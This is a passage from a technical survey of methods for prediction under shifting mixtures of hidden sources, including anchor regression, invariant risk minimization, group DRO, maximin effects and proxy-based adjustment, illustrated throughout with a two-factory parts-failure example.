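| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| No limit (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal predictor has the same error under every shift in x, but it is the best of the four only when the shift is large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, anchor regression minimizes the worst-case squared error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor produced in the training data. These shifts can be up to √γ times as large as those in training, or about 2.2 times for γ = 5.

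The theorem also covers anchors that act on the outcome or on hidden confounders, which invariant causal prediction rules out. Protecting against shifts in a hidden confounder can require a coefficient further from the causal effect. Suppose the anchor moves h instead of x, and the equations are otherwise the same. The errors for γ = 0, 1 and 5 are the same as in the table, but the coefficients now rise from 2 toward 3 as γ grows, because a unit increase in h raises x by 1 and y by 3. A predictor that uses the causal effect of 1 has an error of 5 with no shift, 18 with a shift of 1.8, and 69 with a shift of 4. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that a predictor using the causal effect did worse than least squares at every size of shift.

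A change in the suppliers' shares also acts through a hidden confounder, which is a reason to try anchor regression on the buyer's problem. Suppose the buyer uses the year as the anchor and has the same number of parts from each of the two supplies. Least squares gives a slope of −0.09, so the predicted failure rate is 0.09 lower for hot parts than for cool ones. With γ = 5 the slope is −0.23, and it approaches −0.80 as γ grows. In that limit the predicted failure rates are 0.82 for cool parts and 0.02 for hot ones.

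These predictions are absurd for individual parts, since heat raises the failure rate in both factories, but they give the right total number of failures under any mix of A and B. More hot parts mean a larger share from A, whose parts fail less often, and the extreme slope lets temperature be used to estimate the suppliers' shares. But if all the parts came from B, the squared error per part would be 0.40, compared with 0.25 for least squares.

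The theorem does not apply to this buyer, because it covers shifts in a linear model, which move the hidden variable by the same amount for every data point and can be arbitrarily large. When the shares of A and B change, each part still comes wholly from one or the other, and no share can exceed 100%. The linear model also gives heat the same effect everywhere, but heat raises the failure rate by 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. A large γ worsens predictions for supplies the buyer could receive in order to protect against supplies that cannot exist.

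Anchor regression could still help detect a hidden source. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, if anchor regression and least squares give the same coefficients, there is no confounding and the coefficients have a causal interpretation. A buyer whose slope moves from −0.09 to −0.80 has good reason to suspect a hidden source.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction selects covariates from a list, which is little use when the inputs are the pixels of an image. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization for such problems. As Zuo and Wang summarize it, the method is designed to learn a representation, a function that turns the raw inputs into features, for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. It optimizes predictive accuracy subject to this constraint.

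The constraint has no useful solution for the buyer. Whether a representation of temperature separates hot and cool parts or merges them, the best predictions differ between the two supplies, which is why both sets of covariates failed the invariance test. A model without an intercept could satisfy the constraint by mapping every input to zero, but it would make the same prediction for every part. A more powerful network would not help, because the predictor would need information about the factory to be invariant, and temperature does not determine the factory.

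### Deciding when to use a non-cause

More recently, researchers have questioned whether the same predictor should be used in every environment. Zuo and Wang point out that when some causes are unobserved, a non-causal covariate can serve as a proxy for them. Whether using this proxy improves prediction depends on what shifts between environments.

Paint color can play this role for the buyer. Suppose again that 90% of A's parts and 10% of B's are blue, whatever their temperature. A predictor fitted to equal shares using only temperature, the causal covariate, underestimates the failures in the new order of 1,000 parts by 154. One that also uses color underestimates them by 72, because color carries information about the factory. But if B also started painting all its parts blue, a blue part would no longer be more likely to come from A, and the predictor that uses color would underestimate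 the failures by 363. The error of the predictor that uses only temperature would still be 154.

Zuo and Wang's method is meant to distinguish such cases before any outcomes are observed. It computes summaries of the new covariates, such as their variances and correlations, and uses a rule learned from many training environments to decide which covariates to include. For the buyer, the share of blue parts would be a good summary because it falls from 50% to 18% when only the supply changes, but rises to 99% when B also changes its paint.

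In simulations and two applications, the method predicted better than a fixed set of covariates did, although the gain was small in the application to census incomes. The method needs training environments in which some shifts disrupt the stand-in covariate, because otherwise it cannot learn when to drop that covariate. Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary is enough if a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in its stand-in change the covariates in the same way but require different choices.

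## Training for the worst mix of sources, 2009 to 2026

A buyer who cannot predict the next mix of factories A and B can choose one set of predictions that does tolerably well under every mix. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the largest expected error over a set of possible shifts. Anchor regression does the same for shifts in a linear model, but in the buyer's problem the shifts are changes in the proportions of the sources. The method does not require P(y|x) to stay the same when the mix changes, so the buyer can use it even though no set of covariates passed the invariance test.

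### The worst mix is a single source

Let Lₛ(f) be the expected loss, or average error, of a predictor f on data from source s. If the sources have proportions qₛ and P(x,y|s) stays fixed, the expected loss on the whole supply is

L_q(f) = Σₛ qₛ Lₛ(f)

The proportions are never negative and add up to one, so this is a weighted average, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A supply that comes entirely from the source with the largest loss reaches that limit. Therefore

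max over all mixes q of L_q(f) = max over sources s of Lₛ(f)

Checking each source once is enough to protect against infinitely many mixes. The proof allows the sources to differ in any way, but it requires the possible mixes to include those drawn entirely from a single source.

For the factories, take the squared difference between the predicted chance of failure and the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a survival. If the buyer predicts c for cool parts and h for hot ones, the expected losses are

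L_A = 0.146 + 0.2(c − 0.1)² + 0.8(h − 0.2)²

L_B = 0.210 + 0.8(c − 0.6)² + 0.2(h − 0.9)²

The constants 0.146 and 0.210 are the errors that remain even when the predictions use the factory's true rates, because failure is partly random. The predictor fitted to equal shares has a larger error in B than in A. Moving its predictions toward B's rates lowers the error in B and raises the error in A, and the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal.

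| Predictions for cool and hot parts | Error in A | Error in B | Equal shares | 10% from A, 90% from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.34 (best for equal shares) | 0.194 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.272 |
| 0.56 and 0.47 (best worst case) | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 0.59 and 0.68 (best for 10% and 90%) | 0.381 | 0.219 | 0.300 | 0.236 |

The worst-case predictor has the same error under every mix. Its error is slightly larger than the ordinary predictor's if the shares stay equal, but smaller by a wider margin if B takes over most of the supply. In the new order of 1,000 parts, it underestimates the failures by 77 instead of 154.

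But the worst-case predictor still wrongly ranks hot parts as safer than cool ones, because it is also the ordinary predictor for a supply with 28% from A and 72% from B. This is the least favorable mix, where the best predictor's error is largest. A's share in it is within the range where heat looks protective in the pooled data. With other failure rates, the least favorable mix might have fallen outside that range, and the ranking would have been right by luck. Worst-case training changes the mix that the predictor is fitted to but doesn't remove the confounding within that mix.

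*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) computes a least favorable mix for expert models that are each trained on one source. Engineers who can run only one model, for example because they need fast responses, can train it on that mix instead of guessing the proportions.

### Combining predictors from several sources

In speech recognition, developers often still have a trained model but no longer have the recordings used to train it. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) examines how to combine such models, one per source, when the new data are an unknown mix of the sources.

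An average with fixed weights can fail badly. Suppose one source contains only the input a, with outcome 1, and another contains only the input b, with outcome 0. The first source's predictor always gives 1 and the second's always gives 0, so each is perfect on its own source. Any fixed average of them gives the same prediction for both inputs, and its mean absolute error on an equal mix is 0.5. Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input:

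f_z(x) = Σₛ zₛ Pₛ(x) fₛ(x) / Σₛ zₛ Pₛ(x)

Here fₛ is the predictor for source s, Pₛ(x) is the distribution of its inputs, and the zs are weights that add up to one. Each predictor counts for more on inputs that are common in its source, so in the example the combination is perfect on both inputs.

They prove that if each predictor has an error of at most ε on its own source, some choice of z keeps the error of the combination within ε, plus an arbitrarily small amount, on every mix. By a fixed-point theorem, there are weights for which the combination has almost the same error on all the sources. On the mix with proportions z, its error is at most ε, because the loss is convex and so the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the losses. The error on a mix is a weighted average of the errors on the sources. Since those are nearly equal, none can be much above ε, and neither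 can the error on any other mix. The proof does not show how to compute the weights. Equal weights are easy to use, but with k sources they guarantee only an error of at most kε.

The theorem assumes that a single function relates x to y in every source, so it does not apply to the factories. Each factory's own true rates give an error of 0.146 in A and 0.210 in B. If the theorem applied, some combination of the two sets of rates would have an error of about 0.210 or less on every mix, but no predictor based on temperature alone can have a worst-case error below 0.248. The worst-case predictor still has the form that Mansour and colleagues propose, with weights of 0.28 and 0.72.

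Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, give each source its own regression coefficients but assume that the covariates have the same distribution in all sources. With all variables centered at zero, they choose the one set of coefficients that maximizes the smallest explained variance across sources, where explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. The solution, called the maximin effect, is the weighted average of the sources' coefficients whose predictions have the smallest variance.

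If a single covariate has a slope of 0.1 in one source and 0.3 in another, the maximin slope is 0.1. If the slopes are −0.1 and 0.3, the maximin slope is zero, because any other slope would fit at least one source worse than a slope of zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a maximin effect of zero as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead.

A buyer with factory stamps could subtract each factory's average temperature and failure rate from that factory's records. The slopes would then be 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, with the same temperature variance in both. The maximin slope of 0.1 explains some of the variation in each factory, while a compromise of 0.2 explains none in A. The maximin slope has the same sign as the true effect, but only because subtracting the factory averages, which requires the stamps, has removed the confounding.

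Meinshausen and Bühlmann also consider groups that nobody has recorded. In one example, they predicted the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 recent price movements, with more than half a million training observations. They used three equal blocks of the training period as the groups. Least squares fitted the early part of that period well but did much worse on the test data, while the maximin estimator performed about as well on the test data as on the training data. This is only one example, but it shows that rough groups can be useful when the data are ordered in time. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) extended the idea to sources with different covariate distributions. The maximin effect then depends on the covariates in the new population, so no single effect applies to all populations.

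### Reweighting sources instead of data points

An older form of DRO protects against every reweighting of the individual training points up to some limit. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this accomplishes almost nothing when the aim is to minimize the share of misclassified points. Every mistake has the same loss, so the worst reweighting adds weight to the misclassified points. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training distribution is therefore also the best in the worst case.

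To avoid this, Hu and colleagues adopted latent prior probability change, the assumption Storkey and Sugiyama stated in 2006. All the points from a source must now gain or lose weight together. The user has to group the training points into sources, for example by class, subclass, time or place, whereas the 2006 model infers the sources from the data.

They also limit how far the proportions can move, using a parameter δ. For one common measure of distance, the Pearson divergence, and a moderate δ, the worst-case error is

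average error + √δ × (standard deviation of the error across sources)

With equal shares, the buyer's original predictor has an average error of 0.237 and a standard deviation of 0.044. With δ = 0.5, A's share can range from about 15% to 85%, and the worst-case error is 0.268. If the shares could take any value, the worst-case error would be 0.281, the error in B.

Hu and colleagues found that the method had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in 11 of 12 comparisons on eight datasets. In a test on the Adult census data in which the proportions of the classes could change, the method reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. DRO without groups had a worst-case error of 30.4% and an ordinary error of 15.4%, nearly the same as ordinary training, as the theorem suggests.

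### Group DRO and large neural networks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the worst-source objective to large neural networks and allowed the sources to be mixed in any proportions. Its method, Group DRO, needs a source label for every training point but not at prediction time.

Their best-known test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. The sources are the four combinations of bird and background. Since each source is defined partly by the outcome, P(y|x) differs completely between them.

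The other two tests were similar. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network predicts hair color, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new data from the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
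|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, Group DRO clearly helped only on Waterbirds. A large network can fit every training point almost perfectly, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves little for the worst-case objective to improve. The errors appear on new data, mostly in groups with few training examples. Stopping early prevents such a close fit, so lower loss in one group comes with higher loss in another, and the objective then affects the result. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets.

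The increase from 6.7% to 86.0% on Waterbirds overstates the benefit, because early stopping made ordinary training much worse. Compared with the best result for ordinary training on each dataset, the gains are still large, at 26, 47 and 12 percentage points, and average accuracy fell by only a few points.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to data from patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. The training data reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, and this may change as clinical practice changes.

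### Subpopulations that nobody has labeled

Sometimes nobody can record the source. Lenders in the United States, for example, are generally not allowed to ask applicants about their race. For such cases, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, train a model to perform well on every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the data, whatever defines it. They assume that only the distribution of covariates differs between subpopulations, so P(y|x) is the same in all of them.

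The worst-case loss is then the average of the expected loss at each x over the fraction α₀ of the data where it is highest. This is hard to estimate because most values of x occur only once, and a single high loss may be due to chance. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with x, so they can use neighboring points to judge whether a region is really difficult. Their theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of covariates grows, though the method did better in their experiments than the theory suggests.

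They rank values of x, not individual data points, to avoid mistaking noise for a neglected group. In their toy example, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have noisy outcomes, while the other 15% lie to the left and follow a different slope. DRO on individual points mostly selects points on the right that happen to have large noise. Their method finds the group on the left, which an ordinary regression fits badly.

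This method underestimates the worst-case error for the factories. In the pooled data, the predictor for equal shares has an expected error of 0.25 on cool parts and 0.22 on hot ones, so its error seems to be at most 0.25 for any subpopulation. But factory B makes half of the parts, and the error there is 0.281 because P(y|x) is different in B. A bound for every group that contains at least half of the parts, including groups defined partly by whether the parts failed, would be 0.313, which covers B but is too pessimistic.

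Duchi and colleagues recognize the problem. They note that when predicting whether offenders will reoffend, P(y|x) is likely to differ between racial groups if income and location are unrecorded. They extend the method to hidden confounders, but the bounds are only as tight as the limit on how much the confounders can affect the expected loss.

| Method | Protects against | Source labels needed for training? | Can P(y\|x) differ between sources? |
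|---|---|---|---|
| Mansour and colleagues | Every mix | Yes, or a predictor and input distribution for each source | No |
| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | Every set of coefficients that occurs | No, but they help | Yes, if P(x) is the same |
| Hu and colleagues | Mixes within a set distance of the training mix | Yes | Yes |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Every mix | Yes | Yes |
| Duchi and colleagues | Every subpopulation above a minimum size | No | Only in the extension for confounding |

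### What larger comparisons found

Later studies found that much simpler methods often do as well as Group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave every class or group equal weight in training, either by reweighting the data or by discarding some of it. These methods matched the best existing ones, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them.

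Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms improved accuracy in the worst group for some types of shift but not for others. One type they studied was a group absent from the training data, which no reweighting of the sources can represent. They also found that developers without group labels can do surprisingly well by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. But higher accuracy in the worst group can come with lower precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so the right measure depends on the application.

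Another weakness of training for the worst source is that its guarantee assumes P(x,y|s) is fixed, so it does not protect against changes within a source. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in P(s) from "provenance shift", in which P(y|s) changes. For example, a hospital might first collect notes mainly from patients suspected of drug abuse and later collect them from everyone. Treating each combination of hospital and outcome as a source restores the guarantee, provided that P(x|y,s) stays the same. Tan and colleagues assembled 19 algorithms for such shifts, and removing the correlation between source and outcome from the training data remained a strong baseline.

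Finer groups cannot solve every such problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smallest group in Waterbirds. Most existing methods then lost noticeable accuracy in the worst group, while a method that also allows for changes within groups lost less. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested a similar idea on income prediction, with a shift in people's education. Accuracy in the worst group was 8% for ordinary training, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for the new method. The gain over Group DRO is smaller than the new method's standard deviation of six points, so most of the demonstrated benefit came from Group DRO.

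Developers may also be able to estimate the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapted models pretrained on many tables of data. Across five benchmarks, its method averaged 72.6% accuracy in the worst group with estimated groups and 73.7% with the true groups. Group DRO with the true groups averaged 71.8%. In another test, the estimated groups made the results worse, possibly because they did not match the groups used for evaluation.

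### Limiting the possible mixes

Critics of worst-case training object that it is too cautious, and a variation on the factory example shows how much this caution can hurt accuracy. Suppose B's parts fail with probability 0.5 at either temperature, so that no predictor can have an error below 0.25 in B. The worst-case predictor then gives 0.5 for every part, ignoring temperature even though it helps predict failures in A. Compared with the ordinary predictor for equal shares, it lowers the error in B only from 0.267 to 0.250, but raises the error in A from 0.169 to 0.250.

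One remedy is to measure the error in each source against a baseline, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann do, so that the unavoidable noise cancels out. Another is to exclude mixes that are unlikely to occur. *StablePCA* (2025) allows only proportions within a distance ρ of a best guess, which can come from experts or from a small sample of new data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) centers the allowed weights on a reference value and suggests basing that value on the sources' sample sizes if nothing better is available.

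If the buyer in the original example knows that A will supply at most 15% of the parts, the worst-case predictions become 0.58 for cool parts and 0.61 for hot ones, which now ranks the parts correctly. When A supplies 10%, the error of these predictions is 0.237, almost as low as the 0.236 that a buyer who knew the exact mix could achieve. But knowing that A's share is between 20% and 80% would not help, because that range still contains the least favorable mix of 28%. Narrowing the range therefore answers the objection well only if the buyer knows enough to rule out that mix, and new data that make this possible may also allow the buyer to adapt to the particular new mix.

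The choice of baseline also needs care. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026) considers a predictor that is already in use and may face further changes. If candidates are judged by their worst-case performance relative to the current predictor, and one possible future is that nothing changes, the best choice is always to keep the current predictor. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had noticed the same problem when the baseline is an average of the sources' coefficients. The 2026 method instead favors mixes that are close to the current population and can be estimated reliably from the data.

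### When the training mix should differ from the test mix

A developer who knows the exact test proportions may still do better by training on different ones. González and Abu-Mostafa showed in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (2015) that a mismatch can improve performance on new data. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues worked out in *Shift is Good* (2025) when this happens for mixtures of sources.

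They give the example of a history exam that is 90% European and 10% Chinese. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each topic is 1 divided by the hours spent on it. If the student splits the time 90–10 to match the exam, the overall error rate is

0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2.0%

With 75 hours on European history and 25 on Chinese history, it is

0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%

The reason is diminishing returns. After 90 hours of European history, another hour helps very little, even though the topic makes up most of the exam. At the 90–10 split, an extra hour of Chinese history reduces the overall error nine times as much as an extra hour of European history. At 75–25, an extra hour of either topic reduces it by the same amount.

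If the error on every topic falls as 1/n^α with n examples, the best training shares are proportional to p^(1/(1+α)), where p is the topic's share of the test. With α = 1 this is the square root, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. Moving further, to an even split, brings the error back to 2.0%. Worst-case training would still use the even split, because it guarantees that error on any mix of the two topics. If learning is slower, with α = 1/2, the best split is about 81–19 and the error falls only from 12.65% to 12.29%.

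Medvedev and colleagues prove that with at least three independent sources, some mismatch helps for almost every test mix, as long as more data would reduce the error on at least one source. They also trained a small language model to apply long chains of simple functions, some much rarer than others. Replacing 30% of the training data with examples that covered all the functions equally let the model reach the same accuracy with about 40% as much data. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) reports a related effect in a form of linear regression. Data from a shifted distribution can be more informative than the same amount of target data because they give more weight to patterns that are faint in the target data.

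The exam example assumes that studying one topic does not interfere with the other. Similarly, a buyer with factory stamps can estimate A and B separately, so testing extra parts from the rarer factory can be worthwhile. Without stamps, both factories contribute to the same two predictions, and changing the training mix changes the values they converge to. For a supply with 10% from A and 90% from B, the square-root rule would give a training mix of 25% from A and 75% from B. Even with unlimited data, the predictions would then be 0.56 for cool parts and 0.50 for hot ones, when the correct rates are 0.59 and 0.68.

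## Estimating the new proportions, 2022 to 2026

A buyer who can measure the temperatures of a new order can use them to estimate its mix of factories A and B, and so does not have to prepare for the worst mix. Storkey and Sugiyama built a model on this idea in 2006, but it relied on assumptions about the shapes of the distributions. From 2022, several research groups looked for methods with weaker assumptions, and the shift acquired new names.

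| Name | Is the source recorded in training? | What changes | Is P(x,y\|s) fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent subgroup shift | No | P(s) | Yes |
| Hidden confounding shift | No | P(s) | Yes |
| Subpopulation shift | Yes | P(s) | Yes |
| Provenance shift | Yes | P(y\|s) | No |

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) uses the first name, and Reddy and colleagues use the second. Both names describe mixture component shift. Tan and colleagues define subpopulation shift in the same way, for recorded sources.

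Provenance shift is a different problem. It occurs, for example, when a hospital that collected notes mainly from patients suspected of drug abuse starts collecting them from everyone. For the buyer, it would occur if one factory's parts became more reliable. The buyer could not find that factory's new failure rate by changing its share of the old records.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify changes in data streams by which part of the causal graph changes. A change in the mix of sources is a case of their "confounder drift", in which the distribution of a common cause changes and all other mechanisms stay the same. They prove that the effect of x on y then stays the same for each value of the common cause, while P(y|x) and the average effect can change, as they did for the factories. They also write that invariance-based methods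 suit this kind of drift, but this is true only if someone has recorded the common cause, since the buyer without factory stamps had no invariant set of covariates.

Provenance shift is closest to their "target drift", in which the mechanism that sets the outcome changes. The match is imperfect because the hospital in the example changed which patients its notes covered, and the individual patients need not have changed. A changed mechanism can also look like a changed mix for a while. In what Barboza and colleagues call gradual drift, each new data point comes from either the old process or the new one, so the data are a mixture whose proportions change until the transition is complete.

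### The adjustment formula

Suppose first that the old parts carry factory stamps and the new ones do not. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that this case matters in its own right, because developers often know people's demographic groups in the training data but not when the model is in use. Let P be the old distribution and P* the new one. Since P(x,y|s) is fixed, the failure rates within each source carry over, and

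P*(y|x) = Σₛ P(y|x,s) P*(s|x)

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each source:

P*(s|x) = P(s|x) × [P*(s) / P(s)] × [P(x) / P*(x)]

The last factor is the same for every source, so it only scales the result:

P*(y|x) ∝ Σₛ P(y|x,s) P(s|x) P*(s) / P(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, we compute the sum for failure and for survival, then divide each by the total of the two.

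Only the ratios P*(s)/P(s) are still unknown. Summing the second equation over the sources gives

P*(x) / P(x) = Σₛ P(s|x) P*(s) / P(s)

The left side requires only unlabeled covariates. If the share of hot parts falls from 50% to 26%, and r_A and r_B are the ratios for the two factories, then

0.26/0.50 = 0.52 = 0.8 r_A + 0.2 r_B (hot parts)

0.74/0.50 = 1.48 = 0.2 r_A + 0.8 r_B (cool parts)

The solution is r_A = 0.2 and r_B = 1.8. The old shares were equal, so A now supplies 10% of the parts and B 90%. For hot parts, the adjustment formula gives

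failure: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.356

survival: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.164

The total is 0.52, and dividing 0.356 by it gives about 0.68, the correct rate. The same calculation gives 0.59 for cool parts. Importance weighting would have given every hot part the weight 0.52. The adjustment formula gives hot parts from A the weight 0.2 and hot parts from B the weight 1.8, so it can change the predicted failure rate.

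In an order of 1,000 parts, the number of hot parts varies by chance, so the estimate of A's share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. An error of that size changes the prediction for hot parts by about 0.04. But if A ran 55% of its parts hot and B 45%, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

With images or long medical records, x has too many values for such a table. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then replace x in the equation for the ratios with a summary, such as the output of a classifier that predicts the source. The buyer can measure how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake on the old data, then use those error rates to estimate the true proportions from its predictions on new data. Researchers had already used this technique for prior probability shift, with the outcome in place of the source. When the mix changes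 again, the buyer only has to re-estimate the ratios, without retraining any model.

### Sources that nobody recorded

If the old parts have no stamps either, the buyer must first learn P(s|x) and P(y|x,s). Records of temperature and failure are not enough, because many different pairs of factories would fit them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore add two variables to the training data.

One is a proxy, w, which depends only on the source. The region where a patient lives might be a proxy for income, and paint color is a proxy for the factory. The other is a concept, c, which carries the whole effect of x on y within each source. In medicine, this could be a physician's summary of the raw record. For the buyer, it could be an inspector's record of which seals have hardened, if heat makes parts fail only by hardening a seal.

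Color alone would not suffice, because the buyer would have fewer numbers than unknowns. If there are two factories and every variable has two values, temperature, color and failure give the buyer seven independent numbers, but there are nine unknowns to solve for. Including the state of the seal gives 15 numbers for 13 unknowns. Having enough numbers does not guarantee a unique solution, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the solution is unique under certain conditions.

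The main step of the proof separates the sources. Take 1,000 old parts whose seals have hardened:

| | All | Blue | Hot | Hot and blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 370 |
| Failures | 550 | 135 | 170 | 81 |

Arrange each row as a two-by-two matrix of fractions:

M = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.37]

N = [0.55, 0.135; 0.17, 0.081]

Among parts with hardened seals from the same factory, temperature, color and failure are independent. Each factory's contribution to N is therefore its contribution to M multiplied by its failure rate, so the eigenvalues of M⁻¹N, the factors by which this matrix stretches certain vectors, are the two failure rates, 0.2 and 0.9. The corresponding vectors, (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.1), show that 90% of the parts from one factory and 10% of the parts from the other are blue.

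The buyer can work out the rest from the colors. In the old supply, 74% of hot parts are blue, so 80% of hot parts must come from the factory with mostly blue parts. This gives P(s|x), and similar steps give P(y|x,s). The buyer then needs only the new temperatures to apply the adjustment formula. The method does not reveal which factory is A, but this does not matter because the formula sums over both.

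The proof requires temperature and color each to have at least as many values as there are sources, and both to differ enough between sources for M to have an inverse. The failure rates of parts with hardened seals must differ between the two factories, because otherwise the eigenvalues would coincide and could not separate the factories. Every source in the new data must also occur in the old. Heat must cause failures only through the seal, or the independence within each factory would not hold. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that users typically cannot test such assumptions, because nobody observes the source.

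Their experiments used simulated data with two sources, one of which grew from 10% to 90% of the data. With discrete variables, adaptation reduced the typical error in P*(y|x) from 0.194 to 0.056. For continuous variables, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the observed variables into a guess of the source and then reconstructs them. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

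| Method | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 |
| Covariate shift weighting | 0.327 |
| Label shift weighting, with the true weights | 0.685 |
| Autoencoder that ignores the causal graph | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder that follows the causal graph | 0.813 |
| Adjustment formula, with the true sources | 0.917 |
| Training on labeled new data | 0.919 |

Covariate shift weighting did worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. The adjustment formula nearly matched training on the new data when it had the true sources, so most of the autoencoder's shortfall arose because the sources were hard to recover. A continuous version of the eigenvalue method did worse than no adaptation when the proxy was very noisy. The researchers deliberately chose a case in which ordinary training fails, so these results show that the method can work but not how often it would help in practice.

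### Bridge functions

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not recover the sources. Suppose the buyer has unstamped records from two old supplies, one with equal shares and one with 80% from A, and can see the colors of the new parts.

| Supply | Share of hot parts that are blue | Failure rate of hot parts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.74 | 0.34 |
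| 80% from A | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| New supply | 0.35 | Unknown |

Among hot parts, the chance of being blue and the chance of failing both depend only on the factory, so as the mix of factories changes, the failure rate changes linearly with the blue share. The line through the two old supplies gives a failure rate of 0.68 at a blue share of 0.35. The buyer gets this figure without estimating either factory's share or failure rate.

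In general, the method looks for a bridge function h(w,x) that satisfies

Pᵢ(y=1|x) = Σ_w h(w,x) Pᵢ(w|x)

in every training environment i. For hot parts, h is about 0.11 for blue parts and 0.99 for the others, and 0.35 × 0.11 + 0.65 × 0.99 = 0.68. These values are not failure rates. In the first supply, for example, hot blue parts fail at a rate of 0.22.

Unlike the earlier method, this one needs the proxy in the new data. It also needs at least as many training environments and proxy values as sources, so a third factory would require a third supply and a third color. If the source is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general, although the error may shrink with more environments. A second version of the method needs only one training environment, but it needs both the concept and the proxy in the new data.

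In simulations with three training environments, the bridge function outperformed every rival method in all three tests, by varying margins.

| Test | Pooled training data, AUROC | Bridge function, AUROC | Training on the new environment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

Tsai and colleagues also tried to identify chest X-rays without abnormalities. They resampled real data so that 10% of the women and 90% of the men had a clear X-ray, then changed these rates while keeping equal numbers of each sex. This is provenance shift if sex is the source. It is a change in proportions only if the sources are defined as the patients who fit the original pattern and those who do not. The proxy was the patient's age, and the concept came from the radiology report. The version with concepts recovered much of the lost accuracy.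 The version with several environments failed, possibly because it had only two training environments or because they were too similar, with one of the sources making up 10% of patients in one environment and 20% in the other.

### Fewer variables and weaker proxies

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) does not require the concept variable and uses the proxy only in training. Several training environments can also replace the proxy, and only one of them needs outcome data. The method trains a separate predictor for each estimated source and reweights these predictors when given the new covariates.

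In place of the concept, they assume that for each source there is some x at which that source has probability at least η, where η is more than one half. The error in P(s|x) is then at most of the order of

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

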